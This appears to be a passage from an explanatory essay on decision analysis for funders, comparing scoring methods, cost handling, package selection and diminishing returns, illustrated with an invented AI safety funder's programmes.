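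Schoner responds to this kind of argument by saying that if scarcity matters, it should be a separate criterion. Saaty and colleagues reply that such a criterion would make each option's score depend on which others exist, contrary to the independence that rival methods assume. Schoner accepts that a new option can reverse a ranking if it provides information, but he thinks the new order should then remain if the option is withdrawn. He gives the example of a person who prefers tennis to golf and then considers hiking, which scores the same as tennis. AHP can then rank golf first, even though the person prefers both of the other activities.

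Schoner has the better argument for funding decisions. Receiving a second proposal like D does not in itself make D less valuable, though funding both would if they duplicated each other's work.

AHP users can avoid these reversals by using the "ideal mode" that Saaty and colleagues describe, in which analysts divide each score by that of the best option in the original list and let later options score above 1. Programme E would then score 2 on misuse, the equivalent of 200 points, and the other scores would stay the same. In a simulation by Buede and Maxwell, which Aires and Ferreira summarise, AHP ranked a different option first than an additive value model did in only a small percentage of cases, and the difference in value was rarely large.

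### Choosing between pairs

Many people find it hard to say that one swing is worth 60% of another, but they can usually say which they prefer. The Government Analysis Function reports that such answers are highly repeatable. PAPRIKA, which Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler developed, uses only questions of this kind. A person sees two hypothetical options, each better on one of two objectives, and either chooses one or says that they are equally good. The software skips questions that earlier answers have settled. If someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it doesn't ask about X and Z. It then uses linear programming to find weights that fit all the answers.

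The invented funder could reach its ranking in this way without rating anything. Suppose it must choose between a programme that removes 6% of loss-of-control risk and one that removes both 8% of misuse risk and 4% of concentration-of-power risk. This question involves three objectives, so it would come after the simpler ones. If the funder says the two programmes are equally good, loss of control must have half of the total weight, with the other half divided between misuse and concentration of power.

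That does not yet decide between B and D. D leads if misuse has a weight of 0.3, but B leads by 55 to 50 if the weight is 0.4. The funder next chooses between removing 4% of misuse risk and removing 4% of concentration-of-power risk, and prefers the second. Since 4% is half of the misuse scale but all of the concentration-of-power scale, half of the misuse weight must be less than the whole concentration-of-power weight, so the misuse weight is below one third. The order is D, B, C, A for every such weight, so the funder's two choices have settled the ranking without fixing the exact weights.

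The number of questions increases with the number of objectives and the number of levels on each scale, so the scales have to be fairly coarse. PAPRIKA also uses an additive model, which still requires the objectives to be independent. People have to consider specific amounts to answer, which helps with the range problem, but they are choosing between hypothetical programmes.

MACBETH is another way to avoid numerical ratings. People describe the difference between two options in words, from "very weak" to "extreme", and software finds scores that fit those descriptions. It also flags contradictions, for example if someone strongly prefers A to B and B to C but only weakly prefers A to C. Morton regards MACBETH as fully compatible with the additive model, unlike AHP, because people compare differences in value and can describe swings in the same words.

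### Multiplying scores

Some models multiply the scores instead of adding them, usually after raising each score to the power of its weight. The QALY is a simple example, which multiplies length of life by quality of life. Morton points out that adding the two would make no sense, because a life extension of zero length would still get points for quality.

Rescaling a criterion can't reverse the ranking when a model multiplies scores. If adding programme E halves the other programmes' misuse scores, their overall scores all fall by the same proportion. This is one reason Lootsma and others developed a multiplicative version of AHP.

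But a zero on any objective makes the total zero. With the original scores and weights, D gets 52.7 and C gets 37.4, while A and B get zero because A does nothing about loss of control and B does nothing about concentration of power. Yet among the original programmes, A removes the most misuse risk and B removes the most loss-of-control risk. A funder that can support several programmes has no reason to reject a specialised programme because it leaves some goals to other programmes.

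Another criticism of multiplication, from Saaty and colleagues, is that it can give the wrong answer for measurements that should clearly be added, such as two costs in dollars. The same applies to expected harm, since preventing one catastrophe is still worthwhile even if a programme fails to prevent another.

Multiplication is right for the steps within a single route to less harm, such as the passage of programme D's audit law, compliance with it and its effect. The funder can then add the results for different risks.

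### Outranking methods

All of the methods so far allow a strength on one objective to make up for a weakness on another, except when a multiplied score includes a zero. Outranking methods restrict this. They compare options in pairs and count one as at least as good as the other only if there is enough support for that claim and not too much against it. If neither option passes this test against the other, the two are incomparable.

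ELECTRE, a family of methods that Bernard Roy began in the 1960s, treats weights like votes. In its simplest version, the analyst compares two options by adding up the weights of the objectives on which the first is at least as good as the second. The table shows the result for the invented programmes, with weights of 0.2 for concentration of power, 0.3 for misuse and 0.5 for loss of control.

| Support for this programme (invented) | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
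|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Misuse safeguards | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B: Alignment research | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: Evaluation | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 0.3 |
| D: Governance | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – |

If the funder requires support of at least 0.6, D outranks A and C, and C outranks A. B is incomparable with all three, because in each comparison half of the weight favours B and half favours the other option. The funder can also set a veto, so that an option can't outrank another that beats it by more than, say, 60 points on any objective. A beats both C and D by 62.5 points on misuse, so under this veto neither outranks A, and the only outranking left is D over C.

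A funder that cannot weigh a large cut in one risk against a large cut in another may prefer this partial answer to a total that leaves out this uncertainty. However, incomparability here also depends on the threshold and the veto, which the funder has to choose, so it may not reflect the funder's values. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 would make B outrank each of the others and each of them outrank B.

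PROMETHEE also compares programmes in pairs, but it then averages the results. In the simplest version, each programme gets the full weight of every objective on which it beats its rival. Its positive flow is the average weight it wins against the others, and its negative flow is the average weight the others win against it. D has a positive flow of 0.63 and a negative flow of 0.27, while B has 0.5 for both. PROMETHEE I ranks one programme above another only if neither flow contradicts this, so it can leave some programmes incomparable. PROMETHEE II ranks every programme by its positive flow minus its negative flow. Here both versions give the order D, B, C, A, the same as the additive model.

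The additive model with the corrected weight ranks programme E first, while PROMETHEE II ranks it joint last with A, because it gives E's 16% cut in misuse risk the same 0.3 against each rival as it would give a 9% cut. PROMETHEE users can give more credit for larger differences, but they must then decide how large a difference earns the full weight, which brings back some of the judgements they may have hoped to avoid.

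Outranking does not prevent rank reversals either. Aires and Ferreira describe a study by Wang and Triantaphyllou of two ELECTRE methods, which included ten real cases from published work. In six of these cases, replacing an option that was not the best with a worse one changed which option came first. Figueira and Roy, who defend the methods, say that such results show the methods' limits but do not invalidate them. They also argue that intransitivity, where A outranks B and B outranks C but A does not outrank C, is a weakness only if one insists in advance that preferences must be transitive.

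For a funder, the larger drawback is that outranking orders programmes without measuring their total benefit. For this reason, the Government Analysis Function considers it incompatible with assessing value for money. A funder that mainly wants to exclude programmes with an unacceptable weakness can first set a minimum score for each objective, then use the additive model to rank the programmes that meet every minimum.

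## How should cost and a fixed budget enter the choice?

D ranks first on totals that leave out cost. It scores 56.25 and costs $5 million, while C scores 37.9 and costs $3 million. A funder could ignore this difference in cost, divide each total by the cost to get value per dollar, or add cost as a fourth criterion with its own weight. The table shows the results of each option for the invented programmes. In the last column, cost has 20% of the weight and the three risks share the other 80% in the same proportions as before. The cheapest programme scores 100 on cost and the most expensive scores 0.

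| Programme (invented) | Cost | Total score | Value per $1M | Score with cost as a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Misuse safeguards | $4M | 35 (4th) | 8.8 (4th) | 41.3 (4th) |
| B: Alignment research | $6M | 53.75 (2nd) | 9.0 (3rd) | 43.0 (3rd) |
| C: Evaluation | $3M | 37.9 (3rd) | 12.6 (1st) | 50.3 (2nd) |
| D: Governance | $5M | 56.25 (1st) | 11.3 (2nd) | 51.7 (1st) |

D's cost is a third of the way from the highest cost to the lowest, so D scores 33.3 on cost. Its overall score is 0.8 × 56.25 + 0.2 × 33.3 = 51.7.

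Value per dollar is the benefit-cost ratio from Weinstein and Zeckhauser's rule, with the total score as the benefit. The weights combine a programme's results on several goals into the single number needed for ranking. Using cost as a criterion looks like a compromise, because it rewards programmes both for doing a lot and for costing little. Many multi-criteria studies in health care do this, and the main critics have been health economists.

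### What a weight on cost leaves out

A weight on cost sets how many points each dollar is worth. In the example, $3 million is worth 20 points, so $1 million is worth 6.7. Adding cost shrinks the weights on the three risks by a fifth, so those 6.7 points equal 8.3 points on the original total. D costs $2 million more than C and so loses 16.7 points on that scale, slightly less than its original lead of 18.3. D therefore stays ahead, but C would come first if the weight on cost were 22% instead of 20%.

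Whether 8.3 points is the right value depends on what else the money could buy. Suppose the funder has $7 million and picks D because it has the highest score. The remaining $2 million is not enough for any other programme. With the same $7 million, the funder could pay for both A and C, which together score 72.9 points compared with D's 56.25, even though A ranks last on cost. If the funder had $18 million, it could pay for all four programmes, and cost would be no reason to reject any of them unless the money had some use outside the list. The weight on cost is 20% in both cases because the calculation doesn't include the budget or the alternatives.

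The price also depends on which proposals are submitted. If a fifth programme cost $12 million, the cost scale would cover a range of $9 million instead of $3 million. With cost's weight still at 20%, $1 million would be worth only 2.8 points, and B would overtake C.

In principle, the people who set the weights could work out what else the money would achieve and weight cost accordingly. *Resource allocation in decision support frameworks* quotes a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, which concluded that stakeholders don't know enough to do this. Someone would first have to identify the other uses of the money and score them on the same criteria.

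Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues (2018), in *The use of MCDA in HTA*, show that a weight on cost can mean little when the amounts behind it are undefined. In a German application of EVIDEM, a widely used set of criteria for judging treatments, stakeholders gave a weight of 0.086 to moving from "lower" effectiveness to a "major improvement", and 0.057 to moving from a "substantial" impact on the budget to a "substantial reduction". Taken literally, these weights imply that the stakeholders would pay 51% more than the difference between those two budget impacts for that improvement in effectiveness. There is no way to check whether they would, because nobody had said how much money or health the descriptions stood for.

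### Two studies of the difference in health care

O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe (2016), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, used a simulation to test whether scores that include cost lead to good use of a budget. They invented a set of treatments, each with a cost, a health effect and a second benefit, and a budget too small to fund them all. They then found the combinations on the production possibilities frontier, where a health service can get more of one benefit only by giving up some of the other. A service that values both benefits should choose a point on this frontier, depending on how much it values each.

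Next they scored each treatment. One weight applied to the second benefit and another to net health benefit, which subtracts the health that the same money could produce elsewhere:

net health benefit = health gained − cost ÷ threshold

The threshold is the service's cut-off for cost per unit of health. O'Mahony and colleagues tried a range of weights and thresholds and found the highest-scoring treatments each time.

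These treatments generally did not lie on the frontier, so the service could have had more of one benefit without losing any of the other. The conference abstract does not report how large the losses were, and a small loss might be acceptable in return for a simple method. The finding also applies only when cost is part of the score and the treatments with the highest scores are chosen. It is not evidence against scoring benefit alone and dealing with the budget separately.

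A second abstract, *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis from the Cost-Effectiveness Perspective* (O'Mahony, 2016), points out that the threshold has to fall when a health service counts more kinds of benefit, because the services it cuts to pay for a new treatment also produced those benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that cutting £20,000 of existing services loses one QALY and some fairness that the health service values at a quarter of a QALY. The loss is then 1.25 units of benefit, or one unit for every £16,000. A new treatment that costs £18,000 per unit would pass a threshold of £20,000 but do less good than the services it replaced. Campillo-Artero and colleagues also require multi-criteria analysis to judge the displaced services on every criterion it applies to the new service.

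Wilson, Chua and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Healthcare Interventions*, compared multi-criteria analysis with cost-effectiveness analysis using existing models of treatment for knee osteoarthritis in New Zealand. They gave both models equivalent inputs on effectiveness, cost, the risk of serious harm and the risk of mild-to-moderate harm. The weights in the multi-criteria model came from a survey. They then used each model to rank a comprehensive range of hypothetical treatments.

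The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.51, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. (In the invented example, the correlation between the rankings by total score and by value per dollar is 0.4.) The cost-effectiveness model put less weight on the risks of harm than the survey respondents did. It put much more weight on cost, whatever value the researchers assumed for a QALY.

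The disagreement about harm may well be about values. If people mind side effects more than the QALY implies, a health service has a reason to change how it measures benefit. The low weight on cost is weaker evidence of what people want, because they may not have considered which other treatments the money could pay for. The study compared rankings, not what a fixed budget would buy, so it can't show which model would have done more good.

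### Keeping cost out of the score

Analysts can still use scores and weights despite these problems. Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues recommend leaving all economic criteria off the list and using the score only to measure benefit. In *Incorporating MCDA into HTA* (2018), Marsh, Thokala and colleagues describe how an analyst then divides the extra cost of a treatment by its extra benefit, as in an ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis, but with the multi-criteria score in place of the QALY. *Reconciling ACEA and MCDA* argues that this method is equivalent to a cost-effectiveness analysis that also counts benefits the QALY leaves out, provided that analysts anchor the score to the QALY and use a threshold that reflects what the money could otherwise buy.

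If proposals arrive one at a time, the funder must set its own threshold. With a minimum of 9 points per $1 million, for example, it would accept C and D but reject B, which achieves 8.96. Choosing that minimum is difficult. Marsh, Thokala and colleagues mention two ways to estimate a threshold in health care. Analysts can infer it from past decisions, but an agency that has just adopted a scoring system has no past decisions based on it. They can also measure how benefits change with spending, but this is already controversial for QALYs and would be harder for a broader score.

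This difficulty is the main argument for a cost criterion. *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe*, which describes a project called SELFIE, reports that supporters of such a criterion think nobody can say what one point is worth in general, because every multi-criteria study has its own score. They would rather people traded cost against benefits openly when setting the weights. SELFIE includes cost but acknowledges that this doesn't adequately deal with other uses of the money. It mostly advises on whether to continue or expand pilot programmes, after somebody has decided in principle to invest in that kind of care.

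A funder that considers all its proposals together can work down a ranked list without a threshold, because the competing proposals show what else the money could buy. But they show only the alternatives on the list. According to Marsh, Thokala and colleagues, nobody can score a whole health budget this way, so these exercises usually cover a single programme, such as HIV, and don't show what the money could do elsewhere. An AI safety funder with four proposals has the same problem if it could also wait for better ones.

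Leaving cost out of the score also does no good if the funder then ignores cost when choosing. Colombia's health ministry used a multi-criteria exercise to decide what to add to its package of insured care in 2013. Officials, doctors and citizens scored the candidate technologies, and a survey of 200 people supplied the weights. As Marsh, Thokala and colleagues describe it, the ministry added the highest-scoring technologies until the budget ran out, 70 in all. If it made no further adjustment for cost, an expensive technology with a slightly higher score could have displaced several cheap ones.

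### Choosing a package

Even value per dollar can lead to the wrong choice if the funder can't split programmes, as in the £50 million health example. It then faces the knapsack problem again and needs the best package, not the best-ranked programmes. Let *Vᵢ* be the total score of programme *i* and *cᵢ* its cost, and let *xᵢ* be 1 if the funder pays for the programme and 0 if it doesn't. The funder chooses the *xᵢ* to

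maximise *x*₁*V*₁ + *x*₂*V*₂ + … + *xₙVₙ*

while keeping *x*₁*c*₁ + *x*₂*c*₂ + … + *xₙcₙ* within the budget.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser's formula was the same except that it allowed fractions.

With four programmes there are only 16 possible packages, so the funder can check them all. For several budgets, the table compares the best package with the packages produced by funding programmes in order from each of the three ranked lists, skipping any that the remaining budget can't cover.

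| Budget | Best package (invented) | Its value | By value per dollar | By total score | With cost as a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5M | D | 56.25 | 37.9 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| $7M | A and C | 72.9 | 72.9 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| $8M | C and D | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| $11M | B and D | 110 | 94.2 | 110 | 94.2 |
| $12M | A, C and D | 129.2 | 129.2 | 110 | 129.2 |
| $14M | B, C and D | 147.9 | 147.9 | 147.9 | 147.9 |

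Each list fails at two of these budgets. At $11 million, ranking by value per dollar funds C and D first, which leaves $3 million, too little for either of the others. B and D would use the whole budget and are worth 110 points, compared with 94.2 for C and D, even though C has the best ratio.

If the budget rises by another $1 million, to $12 million, the funder should drop B and fund A and C along with D. A is last on all three lists, but it costs exactly the $4 million left after funding C and D. At $14 million, the funder should fund B again and drop A. So a funder should not permanently reject a programme because it ranks low, or promise to renew one because it was in last year's best package.

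Funding by value per dollar can lose only a limited amount of value. If grants could be any size, the funder with $11 million would spend its last $3 million on half of B and reach 121 points. No package of whole programmes can beat that, so C and D fall short of the best package by at most 27 points. The gap depends on the size of the first programme that doesn't fit, and is usually small for a funder with dozens of small grants. Checking every package is worthwhile for a funder with a few large grants. Thirty programmes can be combined into more than a billion packages, but standard optimisation software can usually find the best one without listing them all.

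B and D are the best choice only if the funder would lose any unspent money. They cost $3 million more than C and D and add 15.8 points, or 5.3 points per $1 million. Each of the four programmes provides more points per $1 million than that. If the funder can keep the $3 million for next year and expects proposals as good as these, it should fund C and D now.

A funder that scores programmes on cost and also applies a budget limit counts cost twice. At $11 million, the scores that include cost total 102 for C and D and 94.7 for B and D, because C gains points for being cheap. But the budget limit already accounts for the cost of both packages. The $3 million that C and D save has no value if the money has no other use.

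Separate budgets can reduce the total score more than any of these ranking rules. If the funder split $12 million equally among four teams, each would have $3 million, and only the evaluation team could afford its programme. The funder would get 37.9 points instead of 129.2. Phillips and Bana e Costa (2007) say in *Transparent prioritisation, budgeting and resource allocation with multi-criteria decision analysis* that the allocations that are best for each unit of an organisation are rarely the best for the organisation as a whole.

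### When one programme depends on another

Adding up the scores of the programmes in a package assumes that they are independent, but governance and evaluation might not be. A regulator may be unable to enforce a safety rule without tests that show whether a system complies. Suppose D loses half its effect on loss of control and half its effect on concentration of power if nobody funds C. Those two effects supply 45 of D's 56.25 points, so D is worth 33.75 points without C.

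| Package (invented), at $11M | Value if independent | Value if D needs C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88.75 | 88.75 |
| A and D | 91.25 | 68.75 |
| B and C | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| B and D | 110 | 87.5 |
| C and D | 94.2 | 94.2 |

C and D are now the best package, and B and D fall to fourth. B and D lead by 15.8 points when the programmes are independent, so C and D are better if D would lose more than about 35% of the two effects.

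To include this in the formula, the funder sets *V* for governance at 33.75 and adds a term for the pair, 22.5 × *x*_C × *x*_D, which is zero unless the funder supports both programmes. D then achieves 6.75 points per $1 million alone and 11.25 with C. If the funder has already chosen D, adding C brings 37.9 points of its own and restores 22.5 of D's. Together, that is 20.1 points per $1 million spent on C.

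Programmes can also make each other less useful. Morton (2015), in *Measurement issues in the evaluation of projects in a project portfolio*, gives the example of hospital care for strokes, which adds less value if the health service has invested in prevention, because fewer people then need it. In the invented example, A and C might prevent some of the same misuse. If A's safeguards prevented all the misuse that C would, the funder should subtract C's 11.25 points for misuse from any package that contains both. A, C and D would then be worth 117.9 points at $12 million, which still beats B and D.

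Four programmes form six pairs, but thirty form 435, and some effects may depend on three or more programmes. Nobody can estimate all of these. A funder could ask its staff which pairs are likely to matter and check whether any of them would change the package. It should also check what other funders already support. If another funder already pays for the tests that governance needs, D keeps its full effect without C, and B and D are again the best choice at $11 million.

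### Why an unfunded programme must score zero

The knapsack formula gives every unfunded programme a value of zero. This is correct only if a score of zero means that nothing changes. If zero instead stands for the worst proposal on the list, the formula treats rejecting any programme as the same as getting the worst result on every criterion.

*On the Choice of Baselines in Multiattribute Portfolio Analysis* (Clemen and Smith, 2009) shows how this can change the best package. In its example, a fictional consulting firm has 2,500 days of programmers' time and eight possible software projects. The firm scores each project on financial contribution, risk and fit with the rest of the business, weighted 25%, 25% and 50%. On each criterion, the worst project scores 0 and the best scores 1. Adding up the weighted scores makes a package of five projects the best choice.

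Clemen and Smith then express the same trade-offs in dollars. Moving from the worst to the best fit, for instance, is worth $912,500, and being in the riskiest category costs $456,250. The eight projects stay in the same order, but the best package now has four projects instead of five because one large project replaces two smaller ones.

| | Days needed | Score if zero is the worst result | Score if zero is not doing the project |
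|---|---|---|---|
| One large project | 800 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Two smaller projects together | 750 | 0.660 | 0.144 |

The original scores imply that if the firm does not do a project, it loses $13,750 and takes on the highest level of risk, when in fact it loses nothing and takes no risk. Doing nothing should therefore score 0.258, which means every project's score is 0.258 too high. This doesn't affect the ranking of single projects, but it favours two small projects over one large one because the extra 0.258 is counted twice instead of once.

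Morton demonstrates the error with a smaller case. A medical research institute has £200,000, which would pay for either one project that saves 6,000 lives or two that save 4,000 each. The two options are equally good for science. The worst project on the list saves 3,000 lives. If saving 3,000 lives counts as zero, the large project scores 1 for lives saved and the two smaller ones score a third each, so the large one wins although it saves 2,000 fewer people. If someone then proposes a project that saves only 1,000 lives, the zero point moves down to 1,000 and the smaller projects score 0.6 each. The pair now wins with 1.2, even though nobody would fund the new proposal.

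He also proves that, if the value of a package is the sum of its projects' scores, multiplying every score by the same positive number is the only change of scale that can never reverse the order of two packages. Adding a constant to every score can reverse the order, because packages with more projects gain more. Lengths and weights work in the same way as these scores because zero metres means no length at all, whereas zero degrees Celsius is just a convenient point on the scale.

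The mistake is common, perhaps because scoring the worst option as zero is good advice for someone choosing a single option. Clemen and Smith found it in an influential textbook and in published work on hospital budgets, a telecommunications company and the US National Reconnaissance Office. In the National Reconnaissance Office work, one criterion was the risk of finishing late, so the formula treated an unfunded project as if it were very likely to finish late. Morton adds Baltussen and Niessen's illustration, because it sets zero at the least preferred treatment on three of its four criteria.

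Clemen and Smith's solution is to score both doing and not doing each project on every criterion, and to use the difference. To calculate value per dollar, the funder should divide this difference by the project's cost. The score for not doing a project can vary from project to project. For instance, if a project would prevent a loss, rejecting it has a negative financial score. *Baseline value specification and sensitivity analysis in multiattribute project portfolio selection* (Liesiö and Punkka, 2014) offers methods that accept incomplete answers when people find it hard to say exactly what not doing a project is worth.

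This error does not arise with the invented scores, because zero already means no effect, but it could if a proposal did some harm. Suppose programme F costs $3 million, removes 6% of misuse risk and increases loss-of-control risk by 2%. With the original weights, it gains 22.5 points for reducing misuse risk and loses 16.7 for increasing loss-of-control risk, a net gain of 5.8. At $11 million, C, D and F together are worth 100 points, so the funder should still choose B and D.

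But if the funder sets the zero of the loss-of-control scale at F's level, a 2% increase in risk, every programme gains 16.7 points on the old scale. C, D and F together then appear to be worth 150 points, and B and D only 143.3. The funder would choose the package with the harmful programme, mostly because it contains three programmes instead of two.

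## How much should each area get when returns diminish?

A funder that divides a large budget among areas of work can give each area a little more or a little less, whereas a funder of indivisible programmes must choose among whole packages. People usually fund the best opportunities in an area first, so each extra dollar tends to do less good than the one before. To divide the money well, the funder needs to know each area's marginal return, the extra value the next dollar would produce.

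### Equal returns on the last dollar

Suppose adding $1 million to alignment research would produce 5 units of value, and cutting $1 million from governance work would lose 3. Moving $1 million from governance to alignment would then gain 2 units. As more money moves, the marginal return falls in alignment and rises in governance, and the funder should stop when the two are equal. In the best split, therefore, the last dollar given to each funded area does the same amount of good. An area should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than that.

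In symbols, let area *i* receive *xᵢ* and produce a value of *wᵢf*(*xᵢ*), where *wᵢ* is the area's weight and *f* is the returns curve. The funder wants the largest total value from a fixed budget. With diminishing returns, the best split satisfies

*wᵢf*′(*xᵢ*) = *λ*

for every funded area, where *f*′ is the slope of the curve. The number *λ* is the value of one more dollar in the budget, like the critical ratio in Weinstein and Zeckhauser's rule.

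The next table applies this to an invented budget of $100 million. The weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 describe how much value the same spending produces in each area. Unlike swing weights, they include both what the funder cares about and how well the work succeeds.

| Area (invented) | Weight | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 4 | $100M | $53M | $40M |
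| Misuse work | 3 | 0 | $30M | $30M |
| Evaluation work | 2 | 0 | $13M | $20M |
| Governance work | 1 | 0 | $3M | $10M |

With constant returns, a dollar always produces 4 units of value in alignment and at most 3 anywhere else, so alignment gets the whole budget. With square-root returns, an area needs four times the money to produce twice the value. The slope of √*x* is 1 ÷ (2√*x*), so the rule makes each area's money proportional to the square of its weight. The squares are 16, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 30, so alignment gets 16/30 of the budget. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of the money adds the same amount of value. The slope is 1 ÷ *x*, so each area's money is proportional to its weight.

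The choice of returns curve can affect the split as much as the choice of weights. A funder that assumes square-root returns with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 reaches the same split as one that assumes logarithmic returns with weights of 16, 9, 4 and 1. Two funders with the same weights but different curves could therefore differ threefold in how much they give to governance.

Getting the curve moderately wrong loses little value, though. If returns follow a square root and the funder uses the logarithmic split, the loss is equivalent to wasting 3.4% of the budget. Using the square-root split when returns are logarithmic is equivalent to wasting about 7%. Wrongly assuming constant returns is much worse, because it leads the funder to give everything to alignment. If returns follow a square root, that achieves only what the best split would achieve with $53 million. So knowing that returns diminish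 matters more than knowing exactly how fast. Some AI safety funders avoid a formula by having advisers draw a marginal value curve for each applicant.

### Other funders' money

An area's marginal return depends on how much all funders together spend on it. Suppose other funders already spend $50 million on alignment, $10 million on misuse, $20 million on evaluation and nothing on governance. With the new $100 million, the total is $180 million. The funder should work out the best split of that total, then subtract what others already provide from each area's share.

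| Area (invented) | Others spend | Best total, logarithmic | Best addition, logarithmic | Best addition, square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $50M | $72M | $22M | $46M |
| Misuse work | $10M | $54M | $44M | $44M |
| Evaluation work | $20M | $36M | $16M | $4M |
| Governance work | 0 | $18M | $18M | $6M |

With logarithmic returns, alignment gets only half as much new money as misuse work, even though it has the largest weight. If the funder ignored other funders and kept the earlier split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, it would lose as much value as if its budget were about $7 million smaller.

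Small funders should respond even more strongly to other people's spending. With only $20 million to add, the funder should give $12.5 million to misuse, $7.5 million to governance, and nothing to alignment or evaluation. Others already spend enough on alignment and evaluation that another dollar there would achieve less than the last dollar given to misuse or governance.

This assumes that the others don't change their plans in response. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026) analyses donors who add money to a public budget. If the government equalises marginal benefits, it spreads any extra money over every category. A donor who demands a minimum for one category changes nothing if the government would have spent that much anyway.

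For example, a government with $80 million and the same weights and logarithmic returns would spend $8 million on governance. A donor then adds $10 million on condition that governance gets at least $9 million. With $90 million, the government would spend $9 million on governance even without the condition, so the gift raises governance spending by only $1 million. The remaining $9 million goes to the other three areas. To put the whole gift into governance, the donor would have to require that governance get at least $18 million.

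### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders that can't estimate a marginal return directly often build it up from three factors. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, created this framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a version with numbers, for people choosing a career or a cause. It breaks down the good done per extra dollar as follows:

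- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

80,000 Hours calls the first two "scale" and "solvability". When we multiply the three, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal return.

The connection with the returns curve is simple. Let *S* be the value of solving the whole problem and *p*(*x*) the share that spending of *x* solves. The marginal return is *S* × *p*′(*x*), which we can also write as

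*S* × [*x* × *p*′(*x*)] × (1 ÷ *x*)

These are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. With logarithmic returns, the term in square brackets is the same at every level of spending, so importance times tractability is a fixed weight *w* and the marginal return is *w* ÷ *x*. Before the invented funder spends anything, the marginal return is 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08 for alignment, 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 for misuse and 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 for evaluation.

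80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean ten times as much, which lets readers add scores instead of multiplying factors. Suppose that solving a problem would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point (14 points), that the field spends $100 million a year (6 points), and that doubling this would solve 1% of the problem (4 points). Doubling the field would then lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million. A field of that size has about 1,000 staff, so the total of 24 points corresponds to a reduction of 0.00001 percentage points for each extra person. 80,000 Hours calls such figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores for comparing problems.

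The scores also depend on how broadly people define a problem. As 80,000 Hours points out, malaria looks more pressing than global health partly because it is a particularly promising part of global health. Similarly, if a funder splits governance into national and international work and gives each a weight of 1, governance as a whole gets too much money. With logarithmic returns and two equal halves, each half should have a weight of 0.5.

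### When neglectedness misleads

Dividing by current spending is correct only if returns are logarithmic. With square-root returns, tractability rises with spending, so a crowded area is at less of a disadvantage than this division suggests. In the invented example, the marginal return to misuse work is 3.75 times that of alignment work under logarithmic returns, but 1.7 times under square-root returns. *Against neglectedness* criticises 80,000 Hours for giving neglectedness too much weight with very little justification.

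Dividing by current spending gives an area with no spending an infinite marginal return. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

Other people may also have good reasons not to work on a neglected area. Few institutes work directly on preventing the causes of ageing, but 80,000 Hours notes that many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve. Much of the progress probably also comes from other biomedical research, which a count of direct spending leaves out.

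Start-up costs can reverse the conclusion. Suppose returns follow a square root, but governance work needs offices and specialists before it can produce anything. The best split of the $100 million gave governance $3.3 million. If the start-up cost is higher than that, the funder does better to drop governance and divide everything among the other three areas. The more neglected an area is, the more likely it is that nobody has paid this cost yet. A larger budget can justify a higher start-up cost, up to $10 million if the funder has $300 million.

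With increasing returns, the equal-returns rule can lead to the worst split. Suppose that doubling the money in either of two equally valuable areas quadruples the result. Dividing $100 million equally gives both areas the same marginal return, but giving it all to one area would double the total result. In such cases, the funder has to compare whole allocations, not just the return on the next dollar. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase when an area is very small, and thinks this is more likely within a single organisation. For problem areas in general, it expects returns to diminish, most likely logarithmically.

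### What is known about the curve for safety research?

The case for logarithmic returns comes mostly from theory and other fields. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that returns should be roughly logarithmic in any area with many different problems, including research and lobbying. Suppose a field contains five problems that cost $1 million each to solve, five that cost $10 million and five that cost $100 million, all equally valuable to solve. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first five solutions cost $5 million, the next five $50 million and the last five $500 million, so each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same benefit.

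The argument holds only if problems vary widely in difficulty and their benefits don't depend much on difficulty. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than the rest, which some people might expect in alignment research. Because researchers may not know which problems are easiest, Cotton-Barratt modelled a field in which they work on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the last. When spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, which is much closer to the logarithmic curve.

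The number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially, as it would if returns were logarithmic. But Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this trend may have other explanations. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields and closer to a square root in new ones. Since AI safety is a young field, this slightly favours the square-root split, although counting good researchers may be a poor way to measure progress.

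Other studies use different curves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is about technology in general, assumes that the pace of progress rises with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, and also considers a logarithmic version. If a power of 3/4 applied to all four areas, alignment would get $72 million of the $100 million and governance only about $300,000.

Cotton-Barratt shows how to estimate a logarithmic curve from past progress. If medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, then each 3% increase in resources adds about 0.6 months, and a 10% increase would add about 1.9 months. AI safety has no agreed measure of progress, so modellers have to assume a curve instead of estimating one.

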